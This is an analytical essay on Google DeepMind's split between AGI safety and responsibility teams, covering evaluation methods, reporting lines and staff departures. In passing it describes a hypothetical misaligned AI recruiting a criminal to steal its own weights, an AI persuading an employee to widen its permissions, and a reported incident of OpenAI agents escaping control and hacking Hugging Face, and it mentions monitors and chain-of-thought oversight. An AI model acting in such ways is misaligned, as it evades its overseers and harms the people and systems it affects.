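Researchers who start before the harm is visible have little evidence to work with, and may develop safeguards that prove infeasible or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues limit this problem by working on dangers they can foresee from current methods. They defer the rest, including new risks from superintelligence. This approach relies on AI improving without large sudden jumps, so that researchers can foresee the deferred dangers in time.

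ASAT's early work on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering, seems to have been worthwhile. According to Shah and Farquhar, the prevailing opinion a couple of years ago was that this text often misrepresented how a model reached its answer and was therefore useless for supervision. The team thought this was mainly true of easy tasks, and that if a task was so hard that the model needed to write out its reasoning, the text would have to contain useful information. Their experiments supported this, and they believe their work helped produce a tentative industry consensus that chain of thought is worth preserving.

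Another early research direction mostly failed. In 2024 the team's interpretability research focused on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. The researchers tried it on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Both assessments are the team's own, but this one is easier to trust because it is unflattering.

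The evidence that product work would absorb the staff also comes mainly from insiders. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. In 2024 a member of the team guessed that working only on practical safety for current models would slow its research about tenfold. Shah acknowledged in 2025 that AGI safety could, to some degree, lose priority to more pressing work. Google has not tried merging the teams, so nobody can check these estimates, but they are plausible because research on systems that do not exist yet is easier to postpone than fixing a fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

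However, ASAT researchers in a newer area called Deep Alignment now work with the Gemini teams to improve current models. One project examined how different stages of Gemini's later training affect its safety. Shah and Farquhar now think current models probably resemble the ones that will greatly accelerate AI research closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Choices made today may also affect how later models behave, and if AI advances quickly, near-future Gemini models could do the research themselves.

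If aligning Gemini is a good way to prepare for AGI, the team has less reason than before to avoid product work. Farquhar and Shah also admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to useful opportunities with present ones. But a separate team can still choose product work based on what it can learn about later systems, rather than on what users are complaining about.

The last premise is that knowing how to align AI models is not enough, because managers at AI laboratories also have to choose the right methods and have the practical knowledge to apply them. This is one theme of *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, a 2023 podcast from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Farquhar and Shah add that insiders have the strongest models, information about how those models were made, and large amounts of computing power.

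Google uses some of ASAT's work in its systems. ASAT's interpretability researchers helped add probes to Gemini's safeguards. These probes look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. Adding them was a complex change that affected many parts of Google's infrastructure, and Shah and Farquhar credit the Framework with getting such work started well before Google needed it. ASAT and Google's security teams have also built monitors into AI agents that the company uses internally.

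These examples show that specialists can get safeguards adopted when other teams cooperate, but not what happens when a product team objects. Farquhar and Shah say that ASAT prefers knowledge to advocacy, meaning that it mainly supplies evidence and techniques. This may make its advice more trustworthy, but it could be a disadvantage in a dispute over a release date.

Being close to the engineers would help responsibility specialists too, so it is equally a reason to have kept Helen King's staff in the laboratory. The case for a separate AGI team therefore has to rest on the difference in methods, the need to start early and the pull of product work.

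### Harms that cross the boundary

A team that concentrates on severe incidents can miss a harm that builds up through everyday use. Suppose a popular chatbot is slightly too persuasive. An ethics researcher might study its effect on individual users, but across hundreds of millions of people it could change a country's politics without any single conversation doing much damage. Shah and colleagues do not count harms that happen regularly as severe, so their plan would not cover the early signs. They could reply that "observe and mitigate" is the right strategy for frequent harms, but it works only if somebody is watching and can act before the damage becomes hard to reverse.

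Google did notice this danger. ASAT helped the laboratory's ethics and responsibility teams examine manipulation and persuasion in *The Ethics of Advanced Assistants*, and worked with them on later research into persuasion and trust. Google then added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of the Framework. A partner team's research on testing for manipulation informed the risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The boundary did not prevent cooperation in this case, but Shah and Farquhar do not name the partner team, so it is unclear whether that team still works in the laboratory.

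A defence against one danger can make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want is more useful to someone who wants a weapon. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. This trade-off is a good reason for one team to work on both misuse and misalignment, as ASAT does.

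But they also conclude that technical work will not be enough. To prevent a catastrophe from the misuse of aligned AGI, they recommend more robust models, AI control (measures that limit what a model can do even if it is misaligned) and, especially, good governance. ASAT works on robustness and control, and it provides technical tools for governance, such as tests for dangerous abilities, but it can't supply the laws or the agreements between companies.

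A single incident can also fall under two of the plan's areas, for example if a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Shah and colleagues would combine the defences against misuse and misalignment, and they leave open whether such cases need separate defences. This is reasonable when one team is responsible for both areas, but less reassuring when one of the areas is structural risk, because Shah and colleagues assign that work to unnamed institutions outside the laboratory.

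### Dependence on the laboratory's pace

ASAT does not decide how fast Google develops its models, so it could run out of time to finish a promising safeguard. Shah and colleagues think that if AI systems automate AI research, progress could accelerate until people have very little time to notice and fix new problems. They propose automating safety research as well. Safety and capabilities research both involve running experiments and building datasets, so they expect AI to speed up both at similar rates at first, but they can't predict whether this will last. They say safety research may need greater investment if AI ends up helping capabilities research much more, but ASAT would depend on Google's management to provide it.

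Shah is fairly optimistic about the outcome. In a podcast recorded in December 2025 with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said he expected to see problems coming and thought researchers could already make progress on underlying difficulties such as supervising systems more capable than people. He said he was speaking for himself, not Google. He has described a strategy of looking between three months and five years ahead and, if the laboratory is not ready, possibly slowing down, pausing development or talking to governments. But ASAT would have to persuade Google's management to slow down or pause.

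Two researchers who left the team in 2026 were more alarmed. Josh Engels announced on X on 12 September that he had left three weeks earlier to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026), he had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He saw a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, though he could not give an exact probability. He wanted companies to pace development so that capabilities did not advance faster than the ability to align models, and he wanted researchers to find out how well aligned current systems are.

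Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation two days later. DNA India (2026) reported that he feared humanity was running out of time to prevent a catastrophe and believed AI had the potential to kill everyone. He cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped control and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He called on AI companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate their development, and planned to help more people work on catastrophic risks. He also warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*).

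So at least two people who had worked on AGI safety at Google did not think such work was keeping up with AI development. This supports the objection about pace and shows that not everyone on Shah's team shared his optimism. But both men were criticizing the whole industry. In the press reports, neither accuses Google of denying staff or computing power to ASAT, ignoring its advice, or overruling it on a release. The reports also don't link either departure to the transfer of King's team, which took place after Engels had left.

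Two resignations are also weak evidence of what the rest of the team thinks. People who leave may be more worried than those who stay, and those who stay have reasons not to criticize their employer in public. Farquhar and Shah's account of strong support from management could be skewed in the other direction, since it comes from a post meant to attract applicants.

Engels's new job at METR is more relevant to the case for working inside a laboratory. He plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current safeguards are sufficient, questions close to ASAT's own. He evidently thought he could do useful work on them from outside. METR and Redwood Research had already analysed more than 1,300 transcripts from the agents in the Hugging Face incident, including their written reasoning, so outsiders can sometimes study material from inside a laboratory. METR may also find it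 easier to publish conclusions that a laboratory dislikes. But it cannot install a safeguard in Gemini, so Google would still need its own specialists to do that.

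## The case for assessing social and catastrophic harms together

Some of the best arguments against dividing the work come from Google DeepMind's own ethics researchers. They think everyday and catastrophic harms have many of the same causes and that researchers can test for both with similar methods. If they are right, a company that assigns the two kinds of harm to different staff may keep each group from learning what the other has found.

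In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that separate research communities had formed around ethical risks and extreme risks, partly because the communities expected the harms at different times. Weidinger and colleagues thought generative AI was "forcing a collapse of these epistemological silos", because the timescales were converging and the underlying technology was comparable. Their list of harms includes drawing mostly women when someone asks for a nurse and explaining how to create a new biological hazard, and the same model could do both.

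### A companion chatbot at three layers

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" proposes three layers of evaluation (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) that cover both social and catastrophic harms. Researchers don't have to work through the layers in order. For example, they could estimate a model's economic effects from those of an older technology before the model is fully trained.

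Suppose Google built a companion chatbot on Gemini that had a name and a personality, remembered what users told it, and asked how their day went. Suppose it also passed every test at the capability layer. In those tests, testers would send it thousands of messages, some written as if by users who were suicidal or wanted to stop taking their medicine, and score the replies for insults and false statements. They would also check whether the replies got worse in Welsh or Hindi.

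A user who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night may stop calling friends, even if every message is kind and accurate. Someone who has confided in it for a year may follow advice they would have ignored from a stranger. Among harms to human autonomy, Weidinger and colleagues include a similar case in which a system becomes a person's trusted partner and uses that trust to nudge them into unsafe behaviour.

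Researchers could look for these effects at the human interaction layer. They might randomly assign volunteers to a warm version of a chatbot that says it missed them or to a plainer version, then follow both groups for six months. They would measure loneliness, time spent with friends and willingness to act on the chatbot's advice. The study would need to be long and extend beyond the laboratory because, according to a hypothesis the paper cites, isolation from overusing technology may appear only after frequent use, and in the hours between sessions.

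Even a six-month study might not reveal a small effect. If the chatbot reduced the time an average user spent with other people by two minutes a day, ordinary variation among a few hundred volunteers would probably hide the change. Across 50 million users, the lost time would total about 1.7 million hours a day. Researchers could look for the effect at the systemic layer by releasing the chatbot in some regions before others and comparing rates of loneliness. Such effects are hard to establish. Weidinger and colleagues note that people suspected a link between social media and teenage eating disorders long before there was good evidence for it.

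The paper argues that model developers are best placed to test capabilities and application developers to study human interaction, while governments and other outsiders are often best placed to assess systemic effects. Google develops Gemini and sells products built on it, so under this division it would be responsible for the first two. It would also have the usage records that outsiders might need for the third. However, most of the tests the paper identified in 2023 assessed only capabilities.

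People who worry mainly about catastrophe have their own reasons to want studies of how people interact with AI. A misaligned system might have to persuade an employee to give it wider permissions, and its chances would depend partly on how much the employee had come to trust it. Testers can't measure this trust by giving the model a fixed set of prompts. Studies of misuse also need human participants, whose attempts to make a model misbehave show how much difficulty a malicious user would have. Testing whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen therefore partly involves studying how the amateur uses it.

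### Common methods

By April 2024 the laboratory had tried some of this. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* draws on the testing of Gemini. The researchers combined tests for established harms, such as bias and breaches of privacy, with tests for emerging ones, such as AI-assisted production of biological weapons. They found that the theory and practice of evaluating both kinds of harm were "largely a shared enterprise".

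Google DeepMind separated two uses of testing. Development evaluations help engineers improve a model while they are building it. Assurance evaluations inform the decision to release it, and they use prompts that the development team has not seen. Otherwise, engineers might train the model to pass the test. This problem affects tests for social harms, such as racist jokes, as well as tests for catastrophic harms, such as nerve agents.

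Both kinds of testing can also fail in similar ways. A published set of questions becomes less reliable once it enters a model's training data, and good results in an artificial setting may not carry over to real use. If they talked to each other, a bias researcher who had spent months on a test that failed for one of these reasons could save a weapons tester from making the same mistake.

People from both sides of the division wrote the report. The senior authors were William Isaac, who had worked on the three-layer scheme, and Allan Dafoe, who was one of ASAT's leaders that year. But the team was describing its own work and did not compare it with testing by separate teams. The report is good evidence that joint evaluation is practical, but weaker evidence that it finds harms separate teams would miss.

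Outside Google, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) against treating AI safety as mainly a matter of preventing extinction. They think this view puts off researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction more likely to resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found much research on practical problems, such as keeping a system accurate when its data are noisy or preventing a robot from doing damage while it learns.

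Their search was almost certain to find a broad field, because it looked for AI papers containing words that began with "safe", "robust" or "align". The authors acknowledge that it also left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review therefore provides little evidence about whether researchers on noisy data and researchers on superintelligence would gain from working together. A better reason to work together is that some technical problems matter at every stage of AI's development. For example, engineers who learn to make a spam filter harder to fool may later be able to do the same for a monitor that watches a misaligned agent.

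### Small harms that accumulate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who co-wrote that review, also argues that everyday harms could lead to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with a decisive one, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken a society's institutions over many years, until an event the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

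Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals have broken into millions of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots break out, and governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have left people distrustful and divided. Countries are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

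A team that dealt only with severe incidents might prepare for the cyberattack but overlook the loss of trust that made it so destructive. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". The separate frameworks for social and catastrophic risks leave gaps where harms can build up unnoticed. ASAT's plan could have such a gap, because it excludes harms that happen regularly and leaves structural risks to other institutions.

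The thought experiment shows how such a collapse might happen, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate its probability. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is a better example of how fast a crisis can spread than of irreversible collapse. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She considers the complexity a strength, because it directs researchers towards early warning signs, but accepts that the hypothesis needs testing with simulations. Until it is tested, the hypothesis gives Google a reason to watch for interactions between harms but little help in choosing which to work on first.

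*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest, easier-to-accept claim that the harms of present-day AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer agreed on basic facts would probably handle a nuclear crisis less well, even if AI had nothing to do with the crisis. The claim doesn't depend on a tipping point at which many small harms bring down civilization.

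At least one AI expert has raised a similar concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and one answered that people think it comes from "rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This was one of the survey's selected responses, so it is unclear how many others agreed.

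### Whether fear of extinction displaces other concerns

Some ethics researchers argue that the focus on extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now, which is a more serious complaint than missed connections.

The argument is most persuasive when applied to institutions, because money, expertise and regulators' time are limited. People harmed by AI today include applicants rejected by biased systems and workers who look at violent material all day to train models to avoid it. Their cases are well documented, but they usually have little influence over what governments and companies discuss. Extinction has no victims yet, but it would be so much worse than any present harm that it can always be given priority. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call the result a "visibility gap", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). In their view,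 the priorities that dominate AI governance can hide harms that are already on record, including damage to the economy and the environment.

Such a ranking can come from well-meaning people. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about existential risk. Hinton distinguished his concerns from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". A manager who agreed might reasonably keep filling vacancies with alignment researchers.

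Another version of the argument is about commercial interests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out as a chain of premises, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype distracts from the harm AI is doing today. The paper casts doubt on the first premise, because ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have made people more worried about extinction. But it says technology executives could still distract from current harms by resisting regulation and asking to regulate themselves.

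It also notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could affect their brands. A company will want to fix a chatbot that insults its users, whatever it thinks about extinction, so this is a good reply for that kind of harm. It works poorly for the companion chatbot, whose most dependent users may also be its most satisfied customers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives displace concern about current harms. Among the study's 10,800 participants, those who saw the narratives became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms. Emma Hoes wrote in her own summary that people consistently prioritized threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary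 on the study, objects to her calling existential risk "sci-fi doom", but points out that any bias on her part would have been against the result she found.

But although people can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, a laboratory can't spend the same salary on both an alignment researcher and a sociologist. Hoes was cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the experiment as evidence that long-term risks don't distract individuals from present ones, but not as an answer to questions about funding, expertise or what regulators attend to.

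Extinction risk may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. They say campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization. This makes it less likely that such campaigns have crowded out voters' other concerns, but extinction could still dominate discussions among executives and officials.

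Experts' concerns are also spread widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by centralization of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk, so there was some agreement but no consensus.

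However, the same study suggests how a company could neglect a present harm. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which would include dependence on the companion chatbot, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth when experts in each risk rated its severity. A company that assigned staff by severity alone would probably put very few people on it, even if its managers had never mentioned extinction. None of these studies examined how an AI company divides its budget, so the displacement argument remains largely untested within companies.

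### Whether shared methods require a shared team

Even if both kinds of harm require the same methods, that doesn't mean one team should study both. Heart and cancer specialists both rely on randomized trials, but this is not a good reason for a hospital to merge their departments.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* does not argue for a merger either. Its warning against silos is a call for cooperation among a wide range of people who work on safety evaluation and research. It describes the RSC and the AGI Safety Council as separate bodies and proposes no change to either. People from both Google DeepMind and Google Research wrote the report together. If they cooperated well, that weakens the case for putting everyone in one department.

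AGI safety staff also wanted to cooperate. A leader of DeepMind's technical AGI safety work wrote in an online discussion that the company was trying to link technical safety and governance research very closely, so that researchers could design the two together. He added that this also applied to the ethics team. His comment suggests that he did not see specialization as a reason for teams to work in isolation, though it doesn't show how close the links became.

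Weidinger and colleagues do recommend separating the people who evaluate a model from those who develop it. Their reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also want evaluators to have enough staff and computing power, and want results to reach decision-makers in time. Under this arrangement, a single group of testers could still cover both bias and biological weapons.

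Kasirzadeh proposes different kinds of oversight for different risks, rather than a single body for all of them. For decisive risks, she recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns. She is writing about public governance, but a company could follow the same principle by keeping specialist teams and requiring them to share what they find.

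A joint team could also neglect whatever is hardest to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe a trade-off between automated tests, which need few resources and can be run often, and realistic studies, which are slower but more accurate. A manager under pressure to show progress might favour work that produces scores quickly. ASAT's leaders have a related worry that urgent product problems would displace research on future systems.

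But the work that is easiest to measure does not always concern present harms. Testers can score a model's answers to a multiple-choice exam on pathogens in an afternoon, while a proper study of the companion chatbot's effect on loneliness could take a year. In a joint team, the loneliness study might be the first to lose its funding. A merger would not make it easier to follow the closing advice of *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* to measure "what matters, not what is easy to measure".

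Separate teams probably lose most when neither knows what to ask the other. They can easily exchange test prompts, but a suspicion that a persuasion test measures the wrong thing is harder to pass on, because people tend to mention such doubts while working on the same experiment. Google could get much of the benefit of working together without merging the teams, by running joint projects on each new model, keeping a common library of tests, or having staff spend six months in the other team. Both teams would need access to the same unreleased models and usage records, which may be harder to arrange when one belongs to a policy department.

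## The case that reporting lines matter more than the division

Managers, not researchers, decide who gets access to an unreleased model. On another view of Google's arrangement, who each team reports to therefore matters more than how the teams divide the risks.

Suppose a tester finds, four days before a launch, that a new Gemini model sometimes gives useful help with making a nerve agent. She would write much the same report whether she belonged to an AGI safety team or a responsibility team. The outcome depends more on who reads it. If her manager has promised to launch on time, sets her pay and can move her to other work, they both have a reason to call the result borderline.

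Nobody seems to have set out this argument about Google DeepMind in full. The theory comes mainly from Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI who studies how AI companies manage risk. The evidence comes from four occasions when Google moved or lost people whose job was to find problems with its AI.

### Access and independence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett adapts a scheme that banks and many other large companies use. The people who build and sell a product have first responsibility for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise them, set rules and challenge their judgments. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors rather than to management. Schuett thinks the scheme could help AI companies find risks that nobody is covering and improve their precautions. It would also give directors information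 that has not passed through the executives they oversee.

At Google, the engineers who train Gemini are the builders, and Helen King's responsibility staff are the closest match to the specialists. ASAT does some of both jobs, because it tests models for dangerous abilities and helps install safeguards in them. It is less clear who the auditors are. An internal auditor would be a natural choice to do Google's yearly check on whether it is following the Frontier Safety Framework, but there is no public sign that one does.

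The scheme has a mixed record. British banks used it before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had given them a false sense of security, partly because risk and compliance staff lacked the standing to challenge revenue-generating staff. A company can adopt the right formal structure and still have reviewers who are too junior to challenge senior executives.

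Some companies have tried ethics boards instead. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), covers choices such as whether the board sits inside the company, who its members are, whether its decisions are binding and what resources it needs. A member from outside can object at little personal risk, because the company doesn't control her career. But she sees only what the company shows her, and may first hear of a model after its engineers have spent months on it. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI, then dissolved it about a week later after employees protested against its membership.

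Reviewers learn most about a model when they work beside its builders, go to the same meetings and hear about strange results over lunch. They also come to share the builders' deadlines, friends and bosses. Moving reviewers away loosens those ties, but they learn less about the model. A reviewer in a distant department may see the finished model without learning that an earlier version behaved worse or that the engineers changed the training data last month.

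This trade-off is worst when reviewers depend on goodwill for access. Internal auditors usually have a board-approved charter that entitles them to see any record and question any employee, so they can be independent of a department and still find out what it is doing. An AI company could give its safety reviewers a similar right to test every unreleased model and read its training records. Without that right, reviewers who annoy the engineers may wait longer for information.

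One way to compare arrangements is to find the lowest-ranking manager in charge of both the reviewers and the builders. That manager can settle a dispute between them without asking anyone else, and often has a product to deliver. If only the chief executive oversees both, the reviewers are formally more independent, but a chief executive hears only the largest disputes, and the builders may win the rest by default because they have the model.

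### The exits of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google Research. Jeff Dean ran the company's AI research, including both their team and many of the engineers building its language models. Gebru and Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) with colleagues and two linguists at the University of Washington. The paper covered the energy needed to train language models, the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet, and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding.

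Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. In early December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately, citing an email in which she had criticized the company to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. Mitchell then searched her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February.

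Google had reasons that many employers would recognize. Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, instead of the two weeks Google asked for, and had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. A company can reasonably check the quality of work that carries its name. Google also said that Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems, which most large firms would treat as a serious breach. But colleagues of Gebru replied that Google often cleared papers at a day's notice, and that such reviews normally looked for company secrets rather than missing citations.

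The Ethical AI team was very close to the model builders, but this did not protect it. The managers who judged the paper were responsible for the technology it criticized and could end its authors' employment. Of the four episodes, this one best supports the view that a critic who is close to the model builders but not independent is unsafe. The dispute was about publishing research, however, so it is weaker evidence of how Google treats a reviewer who objects to a product. The exits did not suppress the paper, which appeared in March 2021 under Gebru's name and a thinly disguised version of Mitchell's.

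Moving the team elsewhere in Google might not have helped, because a critic inside a company needs independence from its publicists as well as its engineers. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun requiring researchers that year to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before writing about certain sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Those staff had no model to launch, but they cared how the papers made Google look.

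Google's own remedy, in February 2021, was to put its responsible-AI researchers under one vice-president, Marian Croak. She was a more senior advocate for them but reported to Dean.

### The move and break-up of RESIN

The Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) reviewed projects from across Google against the AI Principles. In 2022 Google moved the team into global affairs, where it belonged to the office of compliance and integrity, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, OODA Loop's summary of a longer article with the same title.

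There is a good argument for putting RESIN there. Compliance officers are used to telling a profitable department that it can't do something, and they lose little when a launch is delayed. RESIN also had to judge work from several divisions that competed for money and attention, so placing it inside one of them would have made the others suspicious. Under Schuett's scheme, specialist reviewers belong in roughly this position. But distance from the builders did not give RESIN the final say. Two Google reviewers tried to stop the release of the Bard chatbot in 2023 and failed.

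The arrangement lasted less than about two years. In January 2024 Jen Gennai, RESIN's founder and director, suddenly left that role, and Google split the team. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* gives the team's size as about 30 people. A Google spokesman said that 90 per cent of them had moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of the company's services, and that 10 per cent, which would be about three people, had stayed where they were. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so most of the reviewers got new bosses without leaving the division, and apparently nobody lost their job.

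Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. This is possible, since someone who has to predict how people will abuse a new image generator could learn a lot from colleagues who have spent years removing abusive images. But some employees doubted the company's commitment, and the timing did not reassure them. That month, Sundar Pichai had put developing AI responsibly at the top of Google's priorities for the year.

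RESIN was separate from the engineers, but its own division's managers could dismantle it in a routine reorganization. An internal audit department is harder to dissolve because the board normally has a say in who runs it.

### The 2024 move into the laboratory

Three months later Google moved another group in the opposite direction. In an April 2024 note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

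In the same note, Pichai announced that he was also moving every team in Google Research that built models into the laboratory, to put the work that used the most computing power in one place. If the responsible-AI teams had stayed behind, they would have been studying models that nobody in their own division was building. Timing also matters, because a researcher who notices that a dataset contains very little Hindi can get engineers to add some before they train the model, but may have to settle for a patch afterwards. Such faults can also become very public. Only two months earlier, Google had suspended Gemini's pictures of people because some were badly inaccurate about history.

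The teams lost some independence in the move. Until April 2024, they reported up to James Manyika and Gemini's builders reported up to Demis Hassabis, so only Pichai had authority over both sides of a dispute. Afterwards, Hassabis could settle one alone. He may have settled such disputes well, but he was also responsible for releasing Gemini.

Pichai sent some responsibility teams to the laboratory and wrote that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into its central trust and safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI. These presumably included most of RESIN. Google therefore had one group working beside the engineers and another checking from a distance, which is close to what Schuett recommends. Pichai said the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer at every level. They could have, if the central team saw the models early enough and somebody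 had to listen to it. Pichai addressed neither point in his note, though he did write that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

Pichai ended the note by telling employees that Google was a business and not somewhere to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He wrote this just after the company had dismissed staff who protested against a contract with Israel, and he was not writing about safety reviews. But a reviewer's job includes objecting to things colleagues want, and reviewers might have wondered which objections would count as disruptive.

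### The leadership change of August 2026

Google changed the top of the laboratory's reporting line before it moved King's team. On 5 August 2026 it announced that Kavukcuoglu would take over from Hassabis, with the rank of senior vice-president, and that Hassabis would succeed Dean as Alphabet's chief scientist. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reported that the separate post of chief executive disappeared. Dean left to start a company. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

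Pichai told staff that the aims were to speed up work on Gemini and to free Hassabis to influence how AGI develops. Google had a commercial reason to hurry. Zhao Ying, citing Bloomberg, reported in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务* that the latest version of the main Gemini model was months behind a planned June release. Zhao also cites Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, who thought the announcement only confirmed an existing arrangement, because Kavukcuoglu had been running the laboratory's research for some time. If so, the announcement changed titles more than it changed who made decisions.

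Three DeepMind engineers reacted more negatively to the change, telling Fortune for *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One called the change a "small step" in a trend already under way. Insider.gr's *Google*, which draws on the Financial Times, also describes a transfer of control to Silicon Valley, intended to turn a scientific research culture into a business built on AI products. According to TIME, DeepMind had worked with a high degree of independence from California for many years after Google bought it in 2014.

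Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the safety or responsibility teams in their published messages, but the change affected those teams. Anyone who stayed in the laboratory now worked under a manager whose duties included the success of the Gemini app. Hassabis had also wanted Gemini to succeed, but he was a founder with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AGI, and a worried researcher could hope that he would support her objections to the schedule. Hassabis still advises Kavukcuoglu, but it is unclear whether he could overrule him.

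### The transfer of the AI responsibility team

Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move King's team into global affairs. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026). Blueprint for Free Speech wrote that the Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board, and that the transfer was part of a broader effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google.

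The team studied chatbot users and, according to Drecksler, also ran the weapons tests on Google's models. That suggests the testing was a regular duty rather than occasional help for ASAT, though it doesn't show how the two teams divided the work.

Staff told their managers that they expected to lose both independence and access. This is surprising, because moving reviewers away from the builders usually makes them more independent, though it reduces their access. Their fear makes sense if global affairs has interests of its own. Suppose the team finds that lonely teenagers who use Gemini every night become lonelier, while lobbyists in the same division are trying to persuade a legislature not to restrict companion chatbots. The head of the division would have an obvious reason to want the study delayed, reworded or kept internal, even though nobody in global affairs has a model to launch.

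The damage from losing access could be harder to notice. Staff feared that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and so fail to ask the right research questions. If the developers were giving the chatbot a memory that lasts for months, a researcher who heard about it during development could design a long study of how users come to depend on it, while one who learned of it from the launch announcement would start when millions of people were already using it. Testers of weapons risks have a similar problem, because a new tool or training method may create an ability that their existing tests don't cover.

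Some members of the team asked to move to research groups that were staying in the laboratory, and Google turned them down. Google may have had a sound reason, because the team might have lost the people who knew how to run its tests if everyone who disliked the transfer had been free to leave. But the refusals also mean that some of the staff now in global affairs would rather work elsewhere, and specialists in testing AI models can easily find other employers.

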